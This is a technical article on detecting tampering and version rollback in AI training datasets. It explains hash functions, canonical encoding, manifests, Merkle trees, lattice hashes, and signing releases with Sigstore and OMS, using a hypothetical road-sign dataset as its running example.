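# Checking AI training datasets for tampering and version rollback

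## What dataset integrity checks are for

A dataset integrity check compares training data with an earlier record of them to find out whether anything has changed. These checks are needed because a machine-learning model takes its behaviour from the examples in its training data, and those examples usually pass through several organisations and many computers before training begins. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies, warns that an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic of the system that learns from them.

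A dataset integrity check can detect changes but cannot prevent them. Shirey (2007) explains in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* that changes remain possible unless a system is free of errors and inaccessible to malicious users, so an integrity service can at most detect and report them. Detection is still very useful for training data, because a job that stops before it reads altered records may lose a few hours of work, while a model that has already learned from them may need to be retrained from the start.

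### The route from collection to training

In a hypothetical example, a university lab collects and publishes a dataset of 400,000 photographs of road signs, each with a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". A company that makes driver-assistance software downloads the dataset to train a sign recogniser.

Volunteers send the lab some of the photographs and the lab copies the rest from websites, so the volunteers and site owners decide what the pictures show. Someone who plants bad examples at this step poisons the dataset before anyone has recorded it, so comparing the dataset with that record later will not reveal the poisoning.

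Lab staff then remove duplicates, crop the pictures, write the labels and set some examples aside for testing. During this curation, any of them can change the dataset, and so can malware on a curator's workstation (a compromised host). They can do so without altering any pictures. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the standards body Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), lists other things an attacker can tamper with: the annotations, the division of the data into partitions, and the order in which the examples are fed to a model.

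The finished release goes into cloud storage, where it may stay for years. An administrator with write access, at the lab or at the cloud provider, can replace files there, and so can anyone who steals that administrator's password. The lab shares the release through its own site and through mirrors, which are servers that other institutions run to carry copies. Both the lab and the mirror operators can serve any files they choose. A dishonest lab is hard to catch because most checks assume the lab's statement about the release is correct and compare everyone else's copies against it.

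During the download a network attacker, sitting somewhere between the lab and the company, can alter, withhold or repeat traffic on an unprotected connection. Encrypting the connection closes that gap and no other: an encrypted download from a mirror with the wrong files delivers the wrong files. (Some datasets are lists of web links, and then a stranger who has bought an expired domain on the list controls part of the download.)

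Finally the company copies the files to its own machines, converts them and feeds them to the training job. Its administrators, and anyone who compromises its hosts, now have the same opportunities to tamper with the data that their counterparts at the lab had before. NSA makes the acquirer responsible for protecting the data against insiders and malicious network activity from the moment of ingest. If a company checks a dataset only at download and then keeps it for eighteen months, that check can't detect changes made during those months.

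### Digests and signatures

Nobody can compare 400,000 photographs with the originals by eye, and a company that had a trustworthy second copy to compare against would hardly need the check. The company can use a hash function instead, which takes a string of bits of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is a single label or the entire archive. If one pixel changes, the digest changes. The lab computes and publishes the digest of its release, and the company computes the digest of its own copy. If the two match, the company can take the copies to be identical.

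Some different files must share a digest, because there are far more possible files than possible digests. The method works because nobody can find such files. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012), a document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two ways of looking for them.

Second-preimage resistance means that, given one input x, nobody can feasibly find a different input x′ with hash(x′) = hash(x). This protects against the storage administrator, who would need a doctored release with the same digest as the one already made public. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest, even when free to choose both. This protects against the dishonest publisher, who could otherwise adjust a harmless release and a harmful one until their digests matched, then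 show auditors the harmless one.

Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages. An attacker who generates n candidate files has about n²/2 pairs among them, and any matching pair will do, so for a 256-bit digest roughly 2¹²⁸ candidates give a fair chance of success. Dang accordingly rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of collision resistance, where N bits means about 2ᴺ operations. Second-preimage resistance starts at 256 bits and, according to NIST's *Hash Functions*, falls by the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the message. A one-tebibyte archive has 2⁴³ bits, or 2³⁴ blocks, which leaves 256 − 34 = 222 bits. Both attacks require far more computation than is feasible.

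The older hash function SHA-1 offers less than 80 bits of collision resistance, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. An example in C2PA's guidance still lists SHA-1 as the algorithm for one of two model files, so anyone verifying a digest should check which function produced it before trusting a match.

Ordinary checksums are not suited to detecting deliberate tampering. Shirey describes a common one, the cyclic redundancy check, as suited to accidental changes, and shows how weak a simple mechanism can be with the example of a single parity bit, which detects an odd number of flipped bits but misses an even number. NSA recommends using "checksums and cryptographic hashes" together to detect tampering. Either can catch corruption from a failing disk, but a person can adjust a file until its checksum matches, so only the cryptographic hash is useful against deliberate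 changes.

Even a strong digest offers no protection if it is stored in the same folder as the data, because the administrator who swaps the photographs can compute a new digest and swap that too. The company therefore needs either a digest from somewhere he cannot reach or a digital signature. To sign, the lab creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and hands out the public one. It then hashes the release and transforms the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The company hashes its own copy and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that digest. As Shirey explains, anyone with the public key can verify a signature but cannot forge one without the private key.

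A signature is no more secure than the hash function it uses. If two datasets share a digest, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Dang therefore rates a hash function's strength for signing by its collision resistance, the lower of the two figures. Signatures are also reliable only if the company has the right public key and nobody has stolen the private one.

### Four attacks, three of them with genuine data

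Suppose the lab has signed three releases of the road-sign dataset. Release 2 corrected the labels of 900 stop signs that release 1 had marked as speed limits, and release 3 added photographs taken at night. Between releases, the lab sends its subscribers a signed batch of new photographs every Monday.

Substitution is replacing, adding or removing records after someone has sealed the dataset by fixing and protecting a digest that commits to the whole version. For example, if a storage administrator relabels 200 stop signs in the company's copy of release 3, the digest no longer matches and the check correctly fails.

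In the remaining attacks, the signatures still verify because the attacker forges nothing. A replay attack presents a genuine message or batch of data again as if it were new. For example, someone on the network delivers last Monday's batch a second time, and the company trains twice on the old photographs and never receives the new ones. Shirey notes that the attacker can be the original sender or a third party who intercepted the transmission.

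Rollback means serving a genuine older version of a dataset in place of the current one. For example, a mirror might send release 1 when asked for the latest release, bringing back the 900 wrong labels with the lab's own signature on them. Equivocation means showing different recipients different versions of the same release. For example, the lab might give the company one "release 3" and a safety auditor another, and sign both.

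People who distribute software have worked on rollback for much longer than people who distribute datasets. The Update Framework's *Security*, which lists the attacks that its design for software updates has to withstand, describes two related attacks. In an indefinite freeze, the attacker keeps presenting files that the recipient has already seen, so the recipient never learns of newer ones. In a mix-and-match attack, the recipient gets files that never existed together. For the road signs, that could be the pictures from release 2 with the label file from release 1. If the lab signed each file separately, every signature would still verify, but a seal over the whole release would fail verification.

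### Integrity, authenticity, freshness, provenance

Four questions are in play here, and people easily take an answer to one for an answer to another.

Integrity means that a dataset's bytes are unchanged. Shirey defines it narrowly as the constancy of data values, which doesn't include whether the information is correct or whether its source deserves trust. A dataset full of wrong labels has perfect integrity if it hasn't changed since it was sealed.

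Authenticity concerns who vouches for the data. It depends on integrity, since nobody can confirm the origin of data that someone has altered in transit. A signature confirms the origin, but Shirey notes that the signed data may date from any time in the past, which matters a great deal for datasets.

Whether a dataset is the current version is a separate question, called freshness. Hashing can't answer it, because release 1 is still the genuine release that the lab signed. For software, under The Update Framework, a client should refuse files older than any it has already seen and recognise when something may be keeping updates from it. Both rules need information from outside the dataset. The first needs a record of earlier versions, and the second needs some expectation of when the next one is due.

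Provenance is where the data came from and what people have done to them since. A dataset can have integrity without known provenance, or the reverse. Suppose the company finds 30,000 photographs of snow-covered signs on an old drive. Their digest matches the one a former employee recorded in 2023, so the bytes have not changed since then, but nobody knows who took the pictures or wrote the labels.

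The lab's release 3 comes with a record of each photograph's contributor, date and crop, and of the two people who agreed on its label. A month after the company downloads the release, an intruder edits the label file on the company's server. The documentation still accurately describes the dataset the lab published, but not the copy on the server, and rereading it will not reveal the change.

### When "integrity" includes provenance

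*AI Data Security*, the most prominent official guidance on the subject, uses the word more broadly. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. NSA (2025) announced it on 22 May and singled out system owners and administrators in the Department of Defense. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published a web edition a day later for large organisations and government.

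In a footnote, NSA and its partners quote the US intelligence community's Data Management Lexicon, which defines integrity by how far people can trust data based on their "provenance, pedigree, lineage" and by whether the data follow the business rules that relate them to other data. For data in movement, the lexicon adds a narrower sense that is close to Shirey's definition: the degree to which the data have "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly".

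The practical advice in the guidance follows the narrow sense of integrity. The footnote belongs to a recommendation to use checksums and hashes, and a separate recommendation covers provenance tracking with a signed, append-only ledger of changes. A supplier who reports "integrity verified" may mean that a hash matched, while a customer who has read the footnote may think someone checked where the data came from. It is safer for the supplier to say which check was run.

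### What signed provenance records add

Provenance records can carry hashes and signatures. The best-known format is C2PA's Content Credentials, which NSA recommends for tracking the origin of media and other data. C2PA (2025) divides a Content Credential, also called a C2PA Manifest, into three parts: assertions, which are statements about a file and its history; a claim, which connects them to the signer; and the claim signature. For datasets, "manifest" usually means something different, a list of the files in a release with a digest for each. Every credential must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding", which is a hash that ties the record to the exact file. Since common dataset formats have no room for an embedded record, C2PA suggests keeping it in a separate file next to the data.

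With this kind of credential, the company knows that the lab signed a specific account of the dataset's history and that nobody has changed the account or the data since. An ordinary signature on the release would not commit the lab to any account of that history.

C2PA expressly declines to judge whether the record is true. The record can also have gaps, because cropping a picture with a tool that does not support the format leaves no entry, and people can remove the record. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, which seems about right.

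Two further limits matter more for datasets than for single photographs. When the company merges the lab's release with its own pictures, it can list the release as an ingredient. But a later reader of the merged dataset usually sees only a note that the ingredient passed validation when the company added it, and C2PA explains that nobody can repeat that check without the ingredient's original data. A credential also doesn't show whether a release is the latest one. A trusted time-stamp shows that a release existed at a certain moment, and the time-stamp on release 1 remains valid after release 3 comes out.

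The table matches each attack on the road-sign dataset to the kind of check that can reveal it.

| Attack | Does the publisher's signature still verify? | Check that can reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | No, unless the attacker holds the signing key | Recompute the digests and compare them with a seal that the attacker could not replace |
| Replay | Yes | Compare the batch's number or digest with a record of the batches already accepted |
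| Rollback | Yes | Compare the version with the newest one seen so far, and with a signed statement of the current version that carries an expiry date |
| Equivocation | Yes | Compare seals with other recipients, or look the seal up in a public log that all recipients can read |

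## Deciding what to seal and computing the digests

Whoever seals a dataset has to choose which bytes to hash, and a later check covers only those bytes. If the road-sign lab hashes its photographs but not its label file, an intruder can relabel every stop sign as a speed limit sign and all the digests will still match.

### Files, decoded records or training input

The photographs take several forms before they reach the model. The lab distributes them as compressed JPEG files. The company's loading code decodes each file into a grid of pixel values, then crops and rescales the grid into the array of numbers that the model receives. For text, the last step is tokenisation, which replaces words and pieces of words with numbers from a fixed vocabulary. The lab or the company can compute digests at any of these points.

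Compressed files are the easiest to seal, because anyone can check them with ordinary tools as soon as the download finishes. But the model trains on images that have been decoded and cropped, so tampering with the decoder or the cropping script changes the training input without changing the files. File digests also cause false alarms, because a mirror that repacks the archive with a different compression setting changes its digest without changing the photographs.

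Sealing decoded records avoids that false alarm. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that checks datasets and models as they load and hashes each image as an array of raw bytes, before any encoding for storage. In its test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, each hashed block is the size of one image, 32 × 32 × 3 bytes, which seems to leave the label outside the block. The hash also has to cover the image's dimensions, because the same 2,048 grey values can make a picture 64 pixels wide and 32 high or one 32 wide and 64 high. The lab has to name the decoder and version it used, because two JPEG decoders can round a pixel differently.

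The arrays or token IDs that enter the model are the data closest to what it learns from. Sealing them lets the lab detect later tampering with the decoder or tokeniser, but if someone altered the cropping script before the sealing, the lab has sealed the altered output. The lab must also reseal the data whenever the image size or vocabulary changes, because every digest changes with it, and outsiders can't check the seal without the exact preparation code. Random crops, and the padding that evens out text lengths within a batch, differ from run to run, so the lab should compute its digests just before those steps.

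A company can seal both the start and the end of this route, as *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) does for about 9,600 recordings of passing vehicles. Each record's entry contains one digest of the original sound file and another of the spectrogram, the chart of frequencies over time on which the model trains. If the sound file matches its digest and the spectrogram doesn't, the change happened during conversion. This requires one extra digest per record and is probably the best default for a company that prepares its own training input.

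### Labels, order, splits and code

Dahme also rates how exposed each stage of a training pipeline is to an attacker who wants to change labels. The annotation files, the list of features and the files that divide the data into training and test sets all rate high, and the raw recordings rate low. His table of defences lists a hash over the spectrogram files as a way to catch changed labels. But the relabelling attack in the same paper leaves the spectrograms untouched, so a hash over files that don't contain the labels can't detect it, and the seal has to include the labels themselves.

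The number of records belongs there as well. If someone drops the last 10,000 of 400,000 photographs, the remaining 390,000 will each pass an individual check, and only a sealed count or a check of the whole set will reveal the gap.

A model learns from its examples in sequence, so a different order can produce a different model. The stored order of the records can be sealed, but the records are usually shuffled before training. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying someone else's training runs, therefore fixes the data ordering and the random seeds alongside the digest of the dataset. Anyone with the seed and the shuffling code can regenerate the order.

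Splits need a seal because moving test photographs into the training set makes the model look better than it is, even if no photograph is edited. Changing a configuration file can do as much damage. For example, changing the line that defines label number 14 as "stop" relabels every stop sign at once. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore puts a digest of the preprocessing in each record's entry, next to the input, the label, the source and the licence.

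Sealing the code can cause false alarms. *kgsteward* (2026), a tool that builds databases of linked facts, computes its checksum over both the source files and the import instructions, so an inconsequential edit to the instructions triggers a rebuild. In a security check, the same edit would set off an alarm, and staff who see an alarm every time a colleague corrects a comment will soon ignore it.

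Berghoff (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, avoids this problem in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* by giving each category of information its own digest and then hashing the category digests together. His categories include the size of the dataset with a numbered list of item digests, the order in which the data is used, and the training method with its random seeds and settings. The road-sign lab could keep one digest for the labelled records, another for the splits and a third for configuration and code. If only the third changes, the lab can review the configuration and code without rechecking 400,000 photographs.

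### Canonical encoding

Two files can hold the same record and differ in their bytes. Here is one record from the label file, in the widely used JSON text format, as two programs might write it:

```
File A:  {"id": 17, "label": "stop", "width": 64}
File B:  {"width": 64.0, "id": 17, "label": "\u0073top"}
```

File B lists the fields in a different order, writes 64 as 64.0, and writes the letter "s" as a numeric code. Any JSON reader recovers the same values from both files, but their SHA-256 digests are completely different. A canonical encoding removes such differences by prescribing exactly one way to write each record. Under the rules described next, both files become `{"id":17,"label":"stop","width":64}` before hashing.

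Gao and Clark (2026), in *Same Data, Different Bytes*, give a complete procedure:

1. Parse the file, reading each number as an exact decimal value.
2. Convert all text to Unicode Normalization Form C, so that an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as an "e" plus an accent become the same.
3. Write the result out under the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of rules for field order, spacing and number format.
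4. Read that output back and confirm that no number has changed.
5. Compute the SHA-256 digest.

Step 4 prevents two records from silently getting the same identifier. A program that stores numbers in the common 64-bit floating-point format reads the photo numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both as the first, so the procedure reports such input as unsupported and doesn't hash it. It also rejects a record that uses one field name twice. This matters for security because some programs keep the first of two "label" fields and others keep the last, so the checking tool and the loading code could read different labels from the same file.

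To measure the benefit, Gao and Clark gave 36 JSON datasets to AI agents running on six models and asked them to accept or reject copies that had passed through an intermediary. With an ordinary checksum, the agents accepted harmless re-encodings and answered a question about the data correctly in 28.5 per cent of trials, compared with 98.8 per cent with the canonical digest. For copies with real changes, the rate of justified rejections rose only from 93.8 per cent with the checksum to 97.4 per cent with the canonical digest. Canonical encoding mainly removes false alarms, at least for the kinds of re-encoding they selected. Someone who always hashes the publisher's original bytes has little need for it.

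The lab's rules can also hide changes, because an attacker can use any difference they ignore. If the rules drop a "notes" field and a later version of the loading code reads it, anyone can write in that field without breaking the seal. Gao and Clark treat 21.5 and 21.500 as equal, and they concede that this is wrong where the number of decimal places shows how precise a measurement was. Their rules do count reordering a list, or turning the number 7 into the text "7", as a change.

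The rules are harder to write for complicated data. *Proof-Gated Publication* (Khan, 2026), which proposes a check on database tables before publication, gives byte-exact rules for text, whole numbers, decimals, dates and missing values, but lists nested records as an open problem. Building the release twice and comparing the results is a sensible test before sealing. *TEMPLAR Wales* (2026), a dataset of Welsh settlements, passed this test when a clean rebuild from the frozen inputs gave the same digests for all four tables.

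### Archive digests and manifests

The simplest seal is a single digest of the whole archive. It covers every byte and the order of the records, but the lab has to hash the entire archive again after correcting even one label. If the digests differ, the company knows that something has changed but not where. To show an auditor that one photograph belongs to the release, the lab has to hand over the whole archive.

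A manifest lists each file in the release with its path, size and digest, and the digest of the manifest serves as the seal. If a photograph changes, the company can find out which one by recomputing the digests and comparing them with those in the manifest. It should also reject any file that isn't listed, since an attacker can add records as easily as alter them. Sorting the lines by path lets everyone produce the same manifest from the same files.

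The list becomes long for a dataset with many small files. For 400,000 photographs, the digests alone take up 12.8 megabytes, and an auditor who wants to check one photograph against the seal needs all of them. Publishers often pack records into larger files to speed up loading, but if each file holds 1,000 photographs, the auditor can narrow a change down only to a group of 1,000.

The digests in a manifest also have to be computed from the files' contents. *kgsteward* reads local files in full, but for a remote file it hashes only the address, plus the date and length that the server reports. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a database needs rebuilding, but it would not detect a server's operator swapping in another file of the same length and reporting the old date.

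### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree gives a short proof for every record. The lab hashes each record to get a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs to get their parents, and continues upwards until a single digest, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification of a public log for website certificates, define the two kinds of digest as follows, where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes:

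leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record)

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

Suppose the dataset has eight records, r0 to r7. The leaves are L0 to L7, and P4–5 is the parent of L4 and L5.

```
                    root
              /              \
          P0–3                P4–7
         /    \              /    \
     P0–1      P2–3      P4–5      P6–7
     /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
    L0  L1    L2  L3    L4  L5    L6  L7
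```

Now someone changes the label in r5 from "stop" to "speed limit 50". L5 changes because its input has changed, and P4–5, P4–7 and the root change in turn. The other eleven digests stay the same. A company that has the original tree can find the altered record by comparing the two trees from the root down. P0–3 matches and P4–7 doesn't, so the change is in the right half. Two more comparisons lead to r5.

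An auditor who holds only the original root can check r5 without seeing any of the other records. The lab sends the inclusion proof, which consists of three digests: L4, P6–7 and P0–3. The auditor then computes

L5 = H(0x00 ‖ r5)

P4–5 = H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)

P4–7 = H(0x01 ‖ P4–5 ‖ P6–7)

root = H(0x01 ‖ P0–3 ‖ P4–7)

and compares the result with the root he already has. With the altered r5, the last line gives a different value. To make it come out right, a forger would have to find a collision in the hash function. The auditor also needs the record's position and the number of records, because these determine which digest goes on the left at each step and when to stop.

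Each doubling of the dataset adds only one digest to the proof. For 2³⁰ records, slightly more than a billion, the proof is 30 SHA-256 digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The proof for any one of the lab's 400,000 photographs has at most 19 digests. Some proofs are shorter when the number of records isn't a power of two. In Laurie and colleagues' example tree of seven records, the last record's proof has two digests, while the others have three.

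The marker bytes prevent a forgery that requires no hash collision. Without them, P0–1 would be H(L0 ‖ L1). An attacker could present the 64 bytes L0 ‖ L1 as a record, do the same with the other three pairs, and produce a dataset of four records with the same root as the real eight. The four records would be gibberish, but a loader that skips unreadable pictures might accept them, leaving the model with nothing to train on. With the markers, the hash input always begins with 0x00 for a record and 0x01 for a pair, so neither can be substituted for the other.

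### What goes into a leaf

Dahme's design for the vehicle recordings gives a useful model of a leaf:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ digest of sound file ‖ digest of spectrogram)

Dahme's leaf ties the label to one particular recording. If the lab sealed labels and photographs in separate lists, swapping the labels of two photographs would change only the list of labels, and a proof for either photograph would still succeed. With Dahme's leaf, the swap changes both photographs' leaves and the root.

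The printed formula needs some care in use. Nothing marks where the identifier ends and the label begins, so identifier 1 with label 23 and identifier 12 with label 3 both begin with "123". An attacker who can edit identifiers could move a digit across the boundary and keep the digest. The formula also has no leaf marker and no position. *PrivaDE* (2025), a scheme for evaluating data before buying them, includes a leaf marker and the record's index. A version for the road signs that combines these precautions would be

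leaf = H(0x00 ‖ index ‖ length of identifier ‖ identifier ‖ length of label ‖ label ‖ digest of photograph ‖ digest of training input)

with the index and the lengths written in a fixed number of bytes. Canonical JSON would do the same job as the explicit lengths.

### Lattice hashes

After correcting one record in a billion-record Merkle tree, a lab only has to recompute that record's leaf and the 30 digests above it, which takes almost no time. But the lab must have kept the tree, which occupies 64 gibibytes (about 2³¹ digests of 32 bytes each). Berghoff points out that giving each parent four children instead of two saves about a third of the storage. This makes proofs longer, because each needs three digests at each of 15 levels, or 45 in total, instead of 30.

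Bellare and Micciancio, in *A New Paradigm for Collision-Free Hashing*, raised the storage objection in 1997 and looked for a digest that people could update from the old digest alone. Their method hashes each piece of the input together with its position and combines the results with an operation that can be reversed, such as addition. One version, LtHash, treats each result as a row of numbers and adds the rows column by column. It is called a lattice hash because its security proof rests on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For records r0 to r(n−1),

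LtHash = h(0 ‖ r0) + h(1 ‖ r1) + … + h(n−1 ‖ r(n−1)) (mod q)

where h is the function that hashes a single record and "mod q" means that each column starts again from zero when it reaches q. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes a version that the company uses to keep copies of a configuration database in agreement. Its digests are 2 kilobytes long, which makes 1,024 columns of 16 bits each, and q is 2¹⁶. If the lab corrects the label in r5, the new digest is

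new = old − h(5 ‖ old r5) + h(5 ‖ new r5)

and this costs the same for eight records as for a billion.

The sum of record hashes has no short inclusion proof, because anyone can subtract the hash of any record, even one that was never in the dataset, and get a remainder that looks like any other digest. A mismatch also doesn't help locate the altered record unless the lab keeps separate sums for parts of the dataset.

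Addition gives the same total in any order, so the sum detects reordering only if each record is hashed together with its position. Leaving the position out is sometimes better. Khan uses a related sum for tables that many machines write in parallel, because a Merkle root would depend on the order in which the rows arrived. He computes one sum over the rows' identities and another over their contents, which distinguishes missing or duplicated rows from altered values. But his sums use a secret key, so they suit checks inside an organisation better than a public release.

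Positions also make deletions slow, since removing the first record renumbers all the others and they must be rehashed. The lab can instead hash each record with a permanent identifier and seal the order separately. Leaving out both the position and the identifier would let an attacker insert 65,536 copies of the same photograph without changing the digest, because with 16-bit columns the copies add up to zero in every column. A sealed record count would reveal the added records.

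Security depends on both how the hashes are combined and how long they are. Bellare and Micciancio show that if hashes are combined with XOR instead of addition, an attacker can construct collisions with ordinary linear algebra. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and is an obvious choice because it takes little compute. Even with addition, an attacker can look for any two groups of records with the same total, which gives far more combinations to try than a search for one matching pair, so a length that is safe for an ordinary digest may be too short for a sum. Gan and Ghodsi chose a lattice hash because it handles shuffled data well, but their sums are 64 bytes long, while Facebook's are 2,048. A publisher who expects deliberate tampering should use the 2,048-byte version unless someone shows that 64 bytes are enough.

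| Method | Work after one record changes | Proof that one record belongs | Locates a change? | Detects reordering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the archive | Hash the whole archive again | The whole archive | No | Yes |
| File manifest | Hash one file and the manifest again | That file and the whole manifest | To the file | Within files, and between files if the manifest records their order |
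| Merkle tree | About log₂ n new digests, if the lab has kept the tree | About log₂ n digests | To the record, if the original tree is available | Yes |
| Lattice hash | One subtraction and one addition | No short proof | No | Only if each hash includes the record's position |

A manifest of files and a Merkle tree over the records are the natural choice for a release that changes a few times a year. A lattice hash makes more sense for a dataset that changes every hour, or one the company wants to check while reading it in shuffled order.

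### Choosing the hash function

MD5 and SHA-1 are no longer safe against someone who can prepare two versions of a file. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced collisions for MD5 in 2004. In 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and then computes endings that make the digests match.

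A volunteer who contributes data could use such a pair too, not just a dishonest publisher. The volunteer could prepare two photographs with the same SHA-1 digest, one harmless and one harmful, and send the lab the harmless one. After the lab seals the release, an accomplice at a mirror swaps in the other. The manifest still matches, and so does a Merkle tree if its leaves contain SHA-1 digests of the files, even when the tree itself uses SHA-256.

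Nobody has published a practical way to make a different file that matches the digest of someone else's file, even for MD5. An old SHA-1 manifest therefore still gives some protection against a storage administrator who had no influence over the contents. With thousands of contributors, though, it is hard to be sure that none of them prepared two different files with the same digest, so the lab should compute new SHA-256 digests while it still has a copy it trusts.

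### Similarity fingerprints

An exact digest can show that two datasets differ, but not by how much. *Datasig*, which the security company Trail of Bits released in 2025, estimates the overlap between datasets from short fingerprints, without access to the data. It could help someone check whether two models were trained on largely the same examples, or track how a dataset changes between versions.

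The tool uses a technique called MinHash. It hashes every item in the dataset, puts the results through 400 different scrambling functions, and for each function keeps only the smallest value. For any one function, two datasets A and B have the same smallest value with a probability equal to their Jaccard index,

J = (number of items in both) / (number of items in either)

so the share of the 400 values that agree is an estimate of J. Trail of Bits puts the error at about 5 per cent and tested the tool on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the full training set and half of it, the true overlap was 50 per cent and the estimate 52.5.

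That is accurate enough for comparing datasets but too coarse for detecting tampering. Suppose an attacker relabels 200 of the 400,000 road signs, and the hash of each item covers its label. Then J = 399,800 / 400,200, or about 0.999, and the chance that all 400 values still agree is J⁴⁰⁰, about 67 per cent. If the attacker changes only one record, the chance is 99.8 per cent. The attacker doesn't have to rely on chance, because at most 400 records supply the smallest values, and anyone with the dataset can work out which they are and alter others.

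## Signing a release and recording it in a public log

The lab signs its releases because anyone who can replace a dataset can also replace a digest stored beside it. A signature has the same weakness if the public key comes from the same place as the data. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how customers can check the models in NGC, NVIDIA's online catalogue. They download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, which contains the public key, all from NGC. An intruder who controlled the catalogue's servers could replace the model, sign the replacement with their own key and serve a matching certificate. Only a customer who had saved the real certificate earlier would notice. The road-sign company should therefore get the lab's key once, by a separate route such as a signed contract, and keep it.

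### From manifest to verified signature

Signing a release takes the lab three steps, and checking it takes the company three more:

1. The lab writes the manifest in a canonical form.
2. The signing tool hashes the manifest and computes a signature from the digest and the private key.
3. The lab publishes the signature as a separate file, which leaves the photographs and labels untouched.
4. The company compares the signer's name or key with the one it expects.
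5. The company checks the signature on the manifest with the public key.
6. The company recomputes the digest of every file, compares the results with the manifest, and rejects the release if any file is missing or unlisted.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also puts checking the signer's identity before checking the files' integrity. In that order, the company can reject a release signed by a stranger without hashing a terabyte of photographs. The paper advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider can tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. For the lab, that means signing when the curators freeze the release rather than when someone uploads it a week later.

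People are most likely to skip step 4, in which the company checks that the lab signed the release. Suppose a mirror operator relabels 200 stop signs, writes a new manifest and signs it under his own name. The signature is valid, the certificate is genuine and every file matches the manifest. Only the signer's name is wrong, so a script that checks only for a valid signature will accept the release.

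Good tools make that question hard to avoid. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of a widely used signing program, gives default settings for signing but none for verification, because the right settings depend on whom the user trusts. IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models which email address to require when they verify a signature. Its instructions print the address once in lower case and once with capitals, and a program that checks for an exact match would accept only one of these spellings. Publishers should therefore test the instructions they give out.

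### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The program writes its signatures in a format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe one signature that covers a whole set of files, so that nobody can combine the weights of one model with the configuration of another. The signature file has several layers:

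```
Sigstore bundle (one JSON file)
├── verification material
│     certificate or key details, and the proof of the log entry
└── signed envelope
      ├── statement: the path and digest of every file
      └── signature over the statement
```

The statement follows in-toto, an existing format for signed claims about software. It can also include other information, such as how the producer made the model, but Maruseac and colleagues leave that for later versions.

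Signers can use a bare key, a certificate from their own organisation, or Sigstore's identity service. For very large files, the program can compute a digest for each section so that several processors can share the work. Each file has its own digest, so someone who needs only part of a release can check just that part.

The program ignores Git's own files by default, so the signature doesn't protect them. IBM's instructions exclude two such paths explicitly. The program hashes whole files rather than individual records, so a lab that packs many photographs into each file should write the Merkle root of the records into a small text file in the same folder before signing.

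### Signing without a long-lived key

Many publishers don't want to guard a private key for years. Sigstore, a set of free tools and services for signing software, lets them sign with an ordinary online account instead. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the procedure for models, and it would work the same way for the road-sign dataset.

A curator starts the signing program, which opens a login page at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After she logs in, the provider issues a token that confirms who she is. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links her email address to a new public key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one release. The program signs the manifest and deletes the private key, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. The company can still check the signature years later, because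 the log entry shows that the signature existed before the certificate expired.

This removes the risk that someone copies the curator's key, but anyone who takes over her email account can sign as her. A corrupt certificate authority could also issue a certificate in her name to someone else. In both cases, the signature needs a log entry to pass verification, so the curator can discover the fraud by watching the log for her address. Sigstore advises signers to do this and is developing a program to do it for them.

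Automated systems can sign too. If the lab builds its releases with GitHub Actions, which runs scripts on GitHub's servers, the certificate names the script's location and branch instead of a person. The company then requires that exact location. This is stricter than accepting anyone with an email address at the lab, because the check rejects a release that a malicious curator signs from her laptop.

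A hub, a website where people share models and datasets, can also sign on behalf of its users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Google's hub Kaggle that signs each model during upload under the uploader's account and shows visitors a "signed" status. The uploader doesn't have to do anything, but the signature proves only that someone used that account to upload those files, so an intruder with a stolen upload password would also get a valid signature.

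### Support for datasets in 2026

When version 1.0 of the signing program came out in April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) described dataset signatures as a later step. The June format lists datasets among the files that one signature can cover. A month later, *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) presented a plan to record models and datasets in a single manifest. In September, the Coalition for Secure AI still expected to extend the approach to datasets "once the software components are in place".

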